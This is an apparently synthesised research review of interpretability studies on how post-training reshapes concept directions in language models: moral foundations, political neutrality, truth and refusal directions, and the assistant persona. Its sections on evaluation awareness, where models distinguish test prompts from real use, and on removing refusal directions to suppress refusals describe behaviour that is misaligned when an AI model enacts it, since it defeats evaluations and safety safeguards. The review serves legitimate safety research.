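Post-training may have brought fairness, loyalty and authority closer together. In the instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 30B, all three distances among these concepts are at most 0.29. Yu and colleagues say the group tightens in several instruct models and attribute this to training that rewards compliance. They show the base models' distances only in heatmaps, where loyalty and authority are already close, so post-training can't be the main reason those two are close.

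A small distance doesn't prove that the model fails to distinguish two foundations, either. The directions come from invented scenes and may transfer badly to Reddit posts. The loyalty scenes are also worded more positively than the authority scenes, with average sentiment scores of +0.21 and −0.19, so the direction between them may partly reflect sentiment. A probe trained on the posts would show whether the model distinguishes the two foundations.

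In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the social norm baseline may also hide part of authority. Steering with the authority direction had less than a fifth of the effect of steering with the care direction, but a combination of the ten autoencoder features closest to the authority direction worked much better. Yu and colleagues suggest that post-training partly hid authority within the social norm direction without erasing it. If training added the same component to both authority and the social norm baseline, subtracting the baseline would remove it, so a common baseline can hide a shared change as well as create an apparent one.

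### A narrower range of political scores

Developers usually want an assistant to stay neutral in party politics. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) examined how this neutrality arises in Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta post-trained with several rounds of SFT, rejection sampling (training on the best of several answers the model writes) and DPO. The paper used a political direction from an earlier study, which trained a probe on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. At layer 18 of the instruct model, this probe distinguished Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUC of 0.935.

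Tam gave the base and instruct models 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be...", and scored each along this direction. Positive scores lean Republican. The scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 in the base model (standard deviation 0.235) and from −0.01 to 0.39 in the instruct model (standard deviation 0.07).

One sentence, about the conservative Heritage Foundation, accounts for the base model's highest value and more than a quarter of its variance. Without that sentence, the base model's standard deviation would still be about 0.20, nearly three times the instruct model's, so the compression doesn't depend on a single prompt.

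The models' text changed accordingly. The base model continued the sentence about the Heritage Foundation in the organization's own voice, while the instruct model described the foundation as a conservative think tank and listed its positions.

Tam concludes that post-training leaves the political direction in place but disconnects it from the output. The probe's accuracy shows that the instruct model represents partisanship. But the study didn't train a probe on the base model, and Tam warns that the base model's scores along the instruct model's direction may not measure politics. The study therefore can't show whether post-training preserved, rotated or replaced the base model's own direction.

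Results for another concept suggest that this gap matters. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) compares the directions for analogy use in base and instruct models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine between them was 0.23 at the instruct model's best layer and at most 0.30 for any pair of layers. If the political direction changed as much, the base model's scores in Tam's study would capture only a small part of its political variation. In Qwen2.5 models, the cosine was only 0.17 to 0.46 at the instruct model's best layer, but the highest cosine over all pairs of layers was 0.94 to 0.97.

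### Other explanations for the compression

The instruct model's activations may have become more alike in general, not only along the political direction. Tam gives no comparable figures for other directions and, unlike Yu and colleagues, doesn't divide the scores by the scatter within groups. Results from a sparse autoencoder trained on the tweets suggest a broader change. The autoencoder represents each activation with 64 of its 32,768 features. Over the 84 prompts, the base model used 706 different features and the instruct model used 244. The prompts include sentences about cooking and science, so the instruct model reused features across very different topics.

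The chat template could explain part of this. The instruct model replied in complete sentences instead of continuing the prompts, which suggests that it received them as user messages while the base model received plain text. If Tam measured the instruct model at the template's final marker, that alone could narrow the range of scores along any direction. Giving both models the same format and measuring a few unrelated directions for comparison would show whether the template contributed.

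One autoencoder feature resembles the shared feature from the additive model. It is most active on tweets with numbered points, statistics and formal language. In the instruct model, it contributed most to the political score on 83 of the 84 prompts. Tam interprets it as a sign of the structured style that post-training teaches. However, a feature active on nearly every prompt would largely cancel out in concept directions.

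Tam's evidence for a disconnection comes from steering with individual features. Adding a feature for anti-Biden rhetoric made the base model call diversity programmes "a joke", but the instruct model still described them in a balanced way. The disconnection isn't complete, because the earlier study changed the instruct model's political stance by steering along the full direction. Tam also notes that steering shifted the political score equally in both models. This follows from the arithmetic, because the shift is the score of the added vector.

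*Represented but misread* supports the general idea that a model can represent information without using it in its answers. After a little training on correct examples, a model's answers about who wrote a text began to reflect information it had represented all along.

The neutral answers in Tam's study also depend on the kind of question. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) places models on an ideological scale by their answers to US election surveys. Three base models, including Llama 3.1 70B, were near the centre, while their instruct versions were close to strong Democrats. Tam argues that survey questions force a choice, while an unfinished sentence lets the model present both sides. Post-training may make political answers more uniform in both cases, but neither result measures how similar concepts are to each other.

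### How compression differs from merging

Compression along a direction shrinks how much activations vary along it. If $w$ is the political direction with length 1 and $c$ is a number between 0 and 1, it changes each activation $h$ to

$$h-(1-c)(h\cdot w)\,w.$$

A concept direction at right angles to $w$ stays the same, and the political direction becomes shorter but still points the same way. Concepts merge when their directions turn towards each other. Tam measured only one direction, so the study can't show merging.

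However, compression can merge two concepts that differ mainly along the compressed direction. Suppose left-wing advocacy has the direction $(-3,1)$ and right-wing advocacy $(3,1)$, where the first number is the political part and the second is shared by all advocacy. Their cosine is −0.8. Compressing the political part to a third of its size gives $(-1,1)$ and $(1,1)$, with a cosine of 0. A second compression by the same factor raises the cosine to 0.8. The two kinds of advocacy would then look like one concept, even though training added nothing to either.

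A probe might still separate the groups perfectly if the scatter within each group also shrank, so the standardised distance is more informative here than the raw range.

### More than a thousand concepts

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) compares each concept with its own opposite, such as warmth with coldness, rather than with a common baseline. For each of 1,036 pairs, two language models wrote 1,000 stories about the concept and 1,000 matching stories about its opposite, with the same characters and situation in each match. The directions are again differences between averages, here over all the tokens of a story after the first 50. The researchers computed these directions for the base and instruct versions of Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

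Related concepts have very similar directions. In the instruct version of Qwen3 8B, warmth has a cosine of 0.943 with empathy, 0.887 with emotional availability and 0.850 with care. Warmth's median cosine with all the other concepts is 0.163.

Much of the similarity among the 1,036 directions comes from a few shared components. The largest, which runs from good to bad, accounts for 23 to 25% of their total squared length in the three instruct models. This component alone would give two concepts a cosine of about 0.24 if both had a typical share of it and pointed the same way along it. It is a real shared feature in the sense of the additive model, but the study doesn't report whether it is weaker in the base models.

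### Testing whether two close directions are distinct

A cosine of 0.943 could mean that warmth and empathy share one direction and differ only through sampling noise. To test this, Scherbakov and colleagues split each concept's stories into two halves and computed a direction from each. The cosine between these two directions shows how reliably the stories determine the concept's direction. They then compared each concept with its closest neighbour, taking the two directions from different halves so that shared noise couldn't make them look alike.

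They convert both cosines into sines, which grow with the angle between the directions. For warmth and empathy, the sine is 0.33. Directions computed from two halves of the same concept's stories typically have a cosine between 0.994 and 0.995. Doubling the number of stories raises a cosine $r$ to about $2r/(1+r)$, or 0.997 here, which corresponds to a sine of about 0.07. The difference between warmth and empathy is therefore about 4.5 times the typical noise. This ratio was above 2.4 for every concept in all three models, so none of the close neighbours were duplicates.

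The test shows that the directions differ reliably, but the difference could come from the stories' vocabulary rather than the concepts. A simple classifier based on word counts typically separated a concept from its opposite with an AUC of 0.986. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore replaced the 60 most distinctive words for each of ten concepts. At layer 21 of Qwen3 8B, eight of the ten resulting directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.94 with the originals.

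A direction can detect a concept well without being estimated reliably. With eight stories on each side, the directions separated new stories with a median AUC of 0.81 to 0.93, but two directions for the same concept had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories, the cosine rose to 0.91 to 0.93. A cosine of 0.92 between a base and an instruct direction in a study of that size is therefore consistent with no change.

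### An indirect comparison of base and instruct models

The figures for neighbours and split halves describe similarity within single models, and the only comparison between base and instruct models comes from an experiment on prompt formats. Scherbakov and colleagues gave the base model plain stories and the instruct model stories in a chat format, so the format and the weights changed together. In Qwen3 8B, the base directions and those from the instruct model's assistant format had an average cosine of 0.962, compared with 0.955 between two chat formats within the instruct model. Post-training therefore rotated the directions no more than a change of format did. Across all formats and all three model families, the lowest average cosine was 0.897.

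These values are far higher than those for analogies in *From Geometry to Behavior*, even for the same Llama model. Post-training may affect how a model represents stories about a concept differently from how it represents the use of a rhetorical device. The format experiment offers some support for this, because the directions that changed most between chat formats concerned how a model presents an answer, such as verbosity or mentioning its training, while directions for violence and comfort barely changed.

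The high cosines between the old and new directions limit how large a new shared feature can be. If the entire change came from post-training adding one feature to all the directions, at right angles to each of them, an average cosine of 0.962 would imply that the cosine between two unrelated concepts rose from 0 to $1-0.962^2$, or about 0.07. Even at the lowest average, 0.897, it would rise to only about 0.20.

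This limit applies only to stories and the layers measured, and it doesn't cover features that are equally active for a concept and its opposite, such as a signal that a story is about morality. Individual pairs could also have converged much more. A cosine of 0.962 is an angle of 16 degrees, and two perpendicular directions that each turned 16 degrees towards the other would have a cosine of about 0.53.

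### What the changes look like together

The table shows two concepts whose average activations start 2 units from the baseline, at right angles to each other. The standard deviation within each group stays at 1.

| Change | Distance from baseline | Distance between concepts | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Both directions double in length | 4.0 | 5.7 | 0 |
| Both directions halve in length | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0 |
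| Only the difference between them halves | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Both gain a shared feature of length 2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.5 |

Distance from the baseline grows both when concepts are amplified and when they gain a shared feature, so either could explain the wider separation of care in Llama 3.1 8B. But a feature added equally to all five foundations should have widened the separation of all five, and Yu and colleagues single out care. The general narrowing in Qwen2.5 7B looks more like compression or greater scatter within the groups, and neither requires the foundations to merge.

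In Llama 3.1 8B, post-training appears to have amplified the moral concept of care but compressed political variation, which is hard to explain by a single change to all concepts. These findings come from two studies that used different texts and measures, so the contrast is suggestive but not conclusive. The clearest hint that concepts merge is that fairness, loyalty and authority are represented close together, but much of that closeness existed before post-training.

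The stories that Scherbakov and colleagues released would allow a direct test. Researchers could give the base and instruct versions of each model the same plain stories and compute the cosine for each of the 536,130 pairs of concepts in both versions. If post-training added one feature to all the directions, most of these cosines should rise together, whereas selective merging would raise only some. Repeating the split-half test in both versions would show which pairs had become indistinguishable.

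## Truth, refusal and prompt framings before and after post-training

Post-training rotates some concept directions much further than others, as the story and analogy directions in Llama 3.1 8B showed. One study found a similar contrast between truth and refusal. Researchers have also begun to follow framings, such as whether a prompt appears to be a test or a real request, through the stages of post-training, but so far they have tracked only the direction between two framings and not the distance.

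### The truth direction in Llama 3.1 8B

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with Meta's Instruct model and with the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B. They found each model's truth direction at layer 12 by subtracting the average last-token activation for false statements, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", from the average for true ones. The models received plain statements, so the chat template should not have affected the result. The cosин similarities between the three directions are high, though the paper shows them only in a heatmap.

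They then tested whether a probe built from the base model's direction works in the other models. They used six sets of statements, building the probe from five and testing it on the sixth. In the Instruct model, the base probe classified 81 to 99% of statements correctly. Its accuracy was always within four percentage points of that of the Instruct model's own probe, and was higher on three of the six sets.

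The base direction can also change the Instruct model's answers. Let $P$ be the probability of the answer "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", averaged over false statements. Adding the truth direction should raise $P$ towards 1, so the effect is the share of the possible rise:

$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}-P_{\text{before}}}{1-P_{\text{before}}}.$$

A rise from −0.8 to 0.82 gives an effect of 0.9. A matching formula applies to true statements, which steering should make the model treat as false. Across the six sets, the base direction scored 0.66 to 0.90 in the Instruct model, and the Instruct model's own direction scored 0.62 to 0.88. Du and colleagues note that Panickssery and colleagues had made a similar comparison with Llama 2, whose base and chat versions had similar steering vectors for multiple-choice questions.

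Truth also becomes slightly easier to detect after post-training. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on up to a million statements. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the answer, such as the branch of the military someone served in. In Olmo 3 7B, the probe's error (1 minus the AUC) was 0.111 in the base model and 0.096 after post-training, with the same template throughout. The SFT, DPO and final checkpoints differed by at most 0.002, so the improvement came with SFT. The improvement is small compared with the drop during pretraining, from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.111.

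In *Represented but misread*, probes detected the truth of negated statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models' answers did not reflect it. Post-training corrected those answers.

Du and colleagues also copied single activations from one model into another while the models judged statements. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained models, but those from the post-trained models often failed in the base model. So although the truth direction stayed stable, post-training seems to have added new representations of facts that the base model can't use, while keeping the old ones usable.

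### Why the refusal direction transfers poorly

Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each model by subtracting its average activation on 128 harmless Alpaca instructions from its average on 128 harmful AdvBench requests. The base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of both post-trained models. They removed the refusal direction from every activation to suppress refusals, and added it at one layer to cause them. The table shows how often three instruct models refused.

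| Instruct model | Harmful requests, no change | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Harmless requests, own direction added | Base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 1% | 95% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0% | 87% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% | 68% | 27% |

The base model's refusal direction has very little effect in Llama and Gemma. Du and colleagues count Qwen as a failure too, but removing the base model's direction in Qwen prevented most refusals, so some of the refusal mechanism must have existed before post-training.

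The low cosine similarity in Llama may partly reflect how the directions were chosen, since the most effective layer and token position was selected separately for each model. All three directions come from layer 11, but the base direction comes from the fourth-last token, the SFT direction from the second-last and the Instruct direction from the last. The base model also received an improvised template instead of an official one. In Gemma, both directions come from the same layer and the last token, so the poor transfer there is better evidence that post-training changed something.

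The subtraction may also measure different things in the two versions of Llama. The base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so its direction probably reflects mostly the topic and wording of the two datasets. In the Instruct model, which refused 98%, the direction also includes whatever leads to a refusal. Post-training could have added a refusal component without changing the representation of harm. If the new component were five times as long as the old direction and at right angles to it, the cosine between the base and Instruct directions would be only about 0.2.

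Adding the base direction made the SFT checkpoint refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 8% for the Instruct model. Du and colleagues suggest that DPO may have reduced the tendency to refuse. But the SFT checkpoint comes from the Allen Institute for AI and the Instruct model from Meta, so they were also trained on different SFT data, and comparing them can't show which training stage caused the difference.

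The harm directions in Olmo 3 may have turned because the whole activation space rotated. Such a rotation would normally turn a truth direction too. In Llama 3.1 8B, the truth direction barely changed, so a general rotation is unlikely to explain the change in refusal there. A shared feature could still explain it, because that feature could cancel out in the truth direction.

Post-training seems to change the strength of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, more than the mechanism behind it. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) ranks attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each attention step, by their effect on sycophantic answers, with separate rankings for early and late layers. Seven of the top ten early heads and nine of the top ten late heads were the same in the base and instruction-tuned models. The strongest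 early heads in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Both models received the same phrasing, but only the tuned model had a chat template, which could account for some of the increase.

### Tests and real use in Olmo 3

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tracked the distinction between real-use and test prompts across checkpoints in the Think line of Olmo 3. They used 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same task, but one indicated that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. For each checkpoint, they subtracted the average last-token activation for the test prompts from the average for the real-use prompts.

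The directions from the SFT, DPO and final Think checkpoints have cosines of at least 0.998 with one another (angles of less than four degrees). Their cosine with the base model's direction is only 0.72 for the 7B model and 0.83 for the 32B model (angles of about 44 and 34 degrees). As with the harm directions, the direction changed during SFT and then stayed almost the same through the later stages. The chat template may have contributed to the change.

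A cosine of 0.998 says nothing about whether the two framings became more alike. If $m_R$ is the average activation for real use and $m_T$ the average for tests, the direction is

$$\hat v=\frac{m_R-m_T}{\|m_R-m_T\|}.$$

The cosine does not measure the distance between the framings, because it divides by that distance. Suppose the two averages are 2 units apart after SFT, 1 after DPO and 0.5 after reinforcement learning, always in the same direction. The cosine between any two stages is then exactly 1, even though the framings have moved much closer together.

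The study's closest measure to a distance is how well the direction separates other prompts. Heidari and colleagues used the direction to distinguish questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark, from real conversations in the WildChat dataset. At the best layer, the AUC was above 0.7 at every checkpoint. It rose clearly at SFT and then remained fairly stable, though the paper shows these changes only in plots. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUC of 0.7 means that the averages are 0.74 standard deviations apart, and an AUC of 0.8 means 1.19. The rise therefore suggests that SFT moved the test questions and real conversations further apart, relative to the spread within each group, rather than making them converge.

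This evidence is indirect, because benchmark questions and real conversations also differ in topic, style and length. The direction is computed from prompt pairs that control for these differences, but the AUC is measured on prompts that aren't matched in this way. In several layers of the Olmo models, the AUC fell below 0.5, meaning the direction ranked the two groups in the wrong order. The direction may therefore represent something narrower than a general distinction between tests and real use.

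Other information also becomes easier to detect after SFT. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracks OLMo 2 7B's representations of information given earlier in a prompt. A probe's accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after SFT, then levelled off. According to the study, this doesn't show when the representation formed, since SFT might only have made it easier for a probe to read.

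A model's behaviour can change at a later training stage while the direction stays the same. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) measured how often the models wrote that they might be in a test. The rate rose at SFT, fell at DPO and rose again during RLVR. Changes in how strongly the direction is active, or in how later layers use it, could produce this pattern without rotating the direction itself.

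### One concept in several question formats

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested whether models represent a concept the same way in open and multiple-choice questions. It covered seven relations between words, including antonyms, translation and past tense, in two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models. Each prompt gave a few examples of a relation and then a new word for the model to apply it to. The prompts were open questions in English, open questions in another language, or multiple-choice questions in English.

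They first looked for the attention heads that drive the answer. They gave the model a prompt with mismatched examples, replaced one head's output with its average output on correct prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The sum of the outputs of the heads with the largest effects is called a function vector.

They then looked for heads whose outputs depend on the relation regardless of format. For each head, they computed the cosine between its outputs for every pair of prompts. They ranked the heads by how well these cosines correlated with a label that was 1 if both prompts used the same relation and 0 if not. They then summed the outputs of the top-ranked heads to form a concept vector.

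The two methods selected almost entirely different heads, sharing none of their top five in any model and at most four of their top 20. For the same relation, function vectors from open questions were nearly orthogonal to those from multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even across different relations. Concept vectors averaged 0.55, so they still carried some information about format, but they grouped mainly by relation.

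The difference also affects what the model writes. Opiełka and colleagues used a prompt that mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French and ended with the word "salty". Adding the antonym function vector from open-ended English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The function vector from multiple-choice questions instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because the answers in those prompts began with a bracket. The concept vector from the same multiple-choice questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points.

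Whether two formats share a representation therefore depends on which part of the model one measures. A full activation contains the outputs of both kinds of head. Suppose it is the sum of a concept part of length $c$ and a format part of length $f$, and that all the different parts are at right angles. The cosines between activations are then

$$\text{same concept, different formats: }\frac{c^2}{c^2+f^2},\qquad \text{different concepts, same format: }\frac{f^2}{c^2+f^2}.$$

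The two similarities always add up to 1. With $c=1$ and $f=2$, they are 0.2 and 0.8. If post-training reduced $f$ to 1, both would be 0.5. Similarity between formats would have risen from 0.2, and similarity between concepts within each format would have fallen from 0.8. In this simple case, formats become more similar as concepts become less similar, so evidence that one has converged doesn't show that the other has.

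Opiełka and colleagues compare formats, not stages of training, so their results don't show whether post-training changes the balance between the two parts.

### Hints in multiple-choice questions

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, added four kinds of hint that pointed to a wrong answer: a Stanford professor's opinion, a block of metadata, a way to exploit the automatic grader, and an improper insider tip. For each kind, they computed a steering vector as the average activation when the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint minus the average when it did not.

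In Gemma 3 12B, three of the four vectors were similar, with cosines between 0.49 and 0.82. In the additive model, the shared part is therefore about one to two times as long as the parts specific to each hint. A common baseline is less of a concern here, because each vector compares answers to prompts with the same kind of hint. Steering with a vector from one hint also made the model mention a different hint about as often as steering with that hint's own vector did.

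The two smaller models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5 9B, gave no comparable result. Steering had no reliable effect in the 4B model. In Qwen3.5 9B, vectors from different sets of questions were moderately similar, but steering usually had little effect. Even in Gemma 3 12B, one vector worked on other sets of questions although its direction did not match the vectors from those sets.

The shared direction in Gemma 3 12B concerns whether the model mentions a hint, not how it represents the hint. It is closer to a response style than to a common representation of the four framings. All three models are instruction-tuned, so it is unclear whether the direction came from post-training.

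### Distances between framings at each stage

None of these studies measures the distance between a model's representations of two framings of the same content before and after SFT and DPO, and no other published study appears to either. A fairly simple experiment could do this. Researchers could present several hundred questions in two ways each, either as a test and as a real request or as an open question and as multiple choice, and give the same text, with the same template, to the base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of Olmo 3.

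*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a possible measure of how similar a model's activations are under two framings. It computes the cosine similarity between the activations for the same question under two prompts, then averages over questions. The paper compares a training prompt with a later test prompt, but the same calculation works for two framings. Because the measure uses raw activations, anisotropy can distort it.

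Distances avoid this problem. Let $\delta_q$ be the activation for question $q$ in one framing minus its activation in the other, and let $\bar\delta$ be the average of these differences over $n$ questions. Then

$$\frac1n\sum_q\|\delta_q\|^2=\|\bar\delta\|^2+\frac1n\sum_q\|\delta_q-\bar\delta\|^2.$$

The first term on the right is a shift common to all questions, such as a signal that the prompt is a test. The second is the part of the framing's effect that varies from question to question. Adding the same vector to both framings changes neither term. Post-training could strengthen the test signal while making the model process questions more uniformly, so researchers should report both terms.

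Both terms should be divided by the average squared distance between different questions in the same framing. Otherwise, a general shrinking of the activations would look like convergence.

Comparing two paraphrases of the same framing would show how much distance comes from wording alone. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) suggests that wording matters most in the earliest layers. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, a transformation fitted to the effect of a reworded prompt predicted the effect of the original prompt well in most later layers. Base models might be more sensitive to wording, so both paraphrases would have to be run on every checkpoint.

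A first answer for tests and real use may need little new work. Heidari and colleagues computed the difference between the two averages, whose length is $\|\bar\delta\|$, before scaling it to length 1. They have released their code, so others could rerun it at each stage and add the scatter and the distances between tasks. Sixteen pairs are too few to precisely estimate the part that varies between questions, but they could show whether the common shift grows or shrinks at SFT.

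## The assistant persona as a candidate shared feature

Post-training teaches a model to answer nearly every prompt as the same character, the assistant, so that character is a natural candidate for a component that the representations of many concepts come to share. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction that separates the assistant from other characters a model can play in the instruct models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Most of this direction seems to predate post-training. The study doesn't address whether the representations of ordinary concepts also contain it.

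### A map of 275 characters

Lu and colleagues started with 275 characters, from consultants and comedians to ghosts and swarms. For each character, a language model wrote five system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation. The model under study then answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per character. A second language model judged whether each response played the character fully, played it while still claiming to be an AI, or didn't play it.

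The researchers dropped the responses in the last group. For the rest, they averaged the middle-layer activations over all response tokens and called these averages role vectors. They averaged full and partial performances separately, so one character could have two role vectors, and each model had between 377 and 463. They also recorded the default assistant's activations by asking the same questions with no system prompt or with one such as "Respond as yourself".

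To find the main differences between characters, they used principal component analysis (PCA). It subtracts the average role vector $\bar r$ from each role vector $r_i$ and finds the direction $p$ of length 1 that maximises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot p\big)^2.$$

This is the first component. Each later component maximises the same quantity among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. It took 4 components to account for 70% of the variance in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

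These numbers are low for models with thousands of dimensions, but they don't show that post-training narrowed the models' representations. Lu and colleagues give no corresponding number for a base model, and each role vector averages many responses to the same questions, which removes most variation unrelated to the role. The persona components also cover only part of what a model represents, accounting for 19 to 34% of the variance in activations across 18,777 ordinary assistant responses.

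### Why the first component looks like the assistant

In all three models, characters such as the evaluator, reviewer and consultant are at one end of the first component, and the bard, ghost and leviathan are at the other. The order of the characters is similar across models, with correlations above 0.92.

The default assistant, which wasn't used to compute the components, is almost at one end of the first component. On a scale where the two most extreme characters are at 0 and 1, it is 0.03 from the nearer end. On each of the next nine components, it is 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearer end.

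Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis directly, as the default assistant's average activation minus the average of the fully played roles. At the middle layer, its cosine with the first component was above 0.71 in all three models. They recommend this definition because the first component doesn't always have the same meaning. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the default assistant was at neither end of it.

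The axis also affects behaviour. When Lu and colleagues steered the models away from the assistant, the models more often took on other identities, and some invented human names and years of work experience. Steering towards the assistant made them less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a harmful character.

Strong steering away from the assistant often produced mystical, theatrical prose, which suggests that the axis also encodes writing style. The role vectors average over the text written in each role, and a bard writes differently from a reviewer. Part of the first component may therefore separate theatrical from expository writing, much as Gangloff's directions for mathematical concepts shared the style of a derivation.

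### Created or selected by post-training

The persona selection model is the hypothesis that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters and post-training mostly selects and refines one of them. If so, the axis should already exist in base models.

Lu and colleagues tested this by giving the base version of Gemma 2 27B the responses that the instruct version had written and repeating the analysis. The base model's first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the instruct model, and the default assistant was again at one end of the first component.

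They also report that the base and instruct vectors for each role had a cosine similarity above 0.99. This is weaker evidence if they compared the vectors before subtracting the average, because a common offset ten times as long as the role-specific parts would give a cosine of 0.99 even if those parts were unrelated.

Both versions of Gemma read the same text, so the test shows that the base model can distinguish these characters when reading. Differences in vocabulary could account for some of this ability.

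A second test avoids this problem. Lu and colleagues computed the axis in instruct models and used it to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B as they completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant produced more descriptions of supportive and professional work, such as therapy and consulting, fewer descriptions of religious callings, and more claims of being friendly or helpful. The direction therefore already had a related meaning before post-training. Lu and colleagues think that the assistant inherits mainly from helpful human characters and acquires other associations later, such as being an AI.

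In its summary of the study, Anthropic writes that the axes of base and post-trained models "looked very similar", but the paper gives figures only for Gemma.

Other traits have a similar history. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) computed directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. The first usable directions appeared within 0.22% of pretraining, though humour had barely emerged by the end. Directions from the base model could still steer the model after SFT, DPO and RLVR. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pretraining, so successful steering doesn't mean a direction has stayed the same.

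*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes detect emotion equally well in base and instruct models, although post-training rearranges the geometry of the representations.

The evidence suggests that post-training places the model's default behaviour near one end of an existing axis rather than creating a new one. If post-training shifted all prompts equally along that axis, the shift would cancel out in concept directions. The persona therefore counts as a shared feature only if prompts about many concepts moved further along the axis than neutral prompts did.

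### From an axis between characters to a component of concepts

PCA can't find a component that all characters have in common, because subtracting the average removes it. Suppose three characters have the vectors $(-1,5)$, $(0,5)$ and $(1,5)$, where the first number is likeness to the assistant and the second is a feature they all share. Their average is $(0,5)$, and subtracting it leaves $(-1,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$. This removes the shared feature, even though it was by far the largest part of each vector. The Assistant Axis is a difference between averages, so it also omits anything that the assistant shares with the other characters.

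To connect the axis with concepts, one has to measure how far concept directions point along it. Let $c_i$ be the cosine between the direction for concept $i$ and the axis. If the parts of the concept directions at right angles to the axis are unrelated, the cosine between two concepts is

$$\cos(v_i,v_j)=c_i\,c_j.$$

For the axis alone to give two concepts a cosine of 0.5, each would need a cosine of about 0.71 with the axis.

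The few available measurements are much lower. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) reports a cosine between the refusal direction and the assistant axis of −0.12 in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.06 in Qwen2.5 7B. If two concepts each had a cosine of −0.12 with the axis, it would add only 0.014 to their cosine similarity.

Two studies of related directions also found small cosines. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), the directions for several characters all had cosines below 0.17 in absolute value with a sycophancy direction, even though some of them changed sycophantic behaviour almost as much as the sycophancy direction did. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) compares many trait directions with a direction for the user's role. Most traits typical of an assistant, such as being cooperative or rational, point modestly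 away from the user direction. Many traits could share a weak component of this kind, yet it would add little to the cosine between any two of them.

The axis can also make concepts less similar. In Qwen3 32B, traits such as transparent and grounded lie towards the assistant end, and enigmatic and dramatic towards the other. If two concepts have cosines of 0.4 and −0.4 with the axis, the axis contributes −0.16 to their cosine similarity. A stronger axis would make concepts on the same side more similar and concepts on opposite sides less similar, whereas the shared feature hypothesis predicts that concepts generally converge.

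Still, the persona doesn't cancel out completely, because a model's position on the axis depends on the topic. Lu and colleagues simulated long conversations and found that the user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variance in that position. Practical instructions and technical questions kept the models close to the assistant, while emotional confessions and questions about the model's own nature moved them away. If the neutral prompts are practical tasks, the directions for loneliness and consciousness could both gain a component pointing away from the assistant. This would affect only some concepts. Lu and colleagues also measured the responses, so the effect may not appear at the last token of a prompt.

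Researchers could run the direct test described earlier for the shared feature hypothesis with the axis as the candidate for $g$. They would compute every $c_i$ in the base and instruct models and check whether $c_i c_j$ rose by as much as the cosine between concepts $i$ and $j$.

### An assistant from a frozen base model

If the assistant already exists in the base model, a small change might be enough to bring it out. The LessWrong post *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* tries to do this with Qwen3-4B-Base without changing its weights. It adds one learned vector to the activations at each of the model's 36 layers, or three per layer in some runs, and uses the same vectors for every token of every prompt.

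The vectors were trained with the SFT objective on conversations from the Tülu 3 dataset, including the user's messages as well as the assistant's. They contained about 92,000 numbers in the smaller version and 276,000 in the larger, or at most 0.007% of the model's roughly four billion parameters. Despite the post's title, this is a form of post-training, but an extremely restricted one.

The author ran the training 11 times with 100 to 20,000 examples. Two runs produced gibberish. In the best of the others, the model followed instructions, called itself an AI assistant and came close to the official instruct model on a small test. Its main weakness was that it often wrote the user's next message instead of ending its turn. With one set of vectors, trained on only 1,250 examples, the model could typically sustain six to eight exchanges when the author increased the vectors' strength by half.

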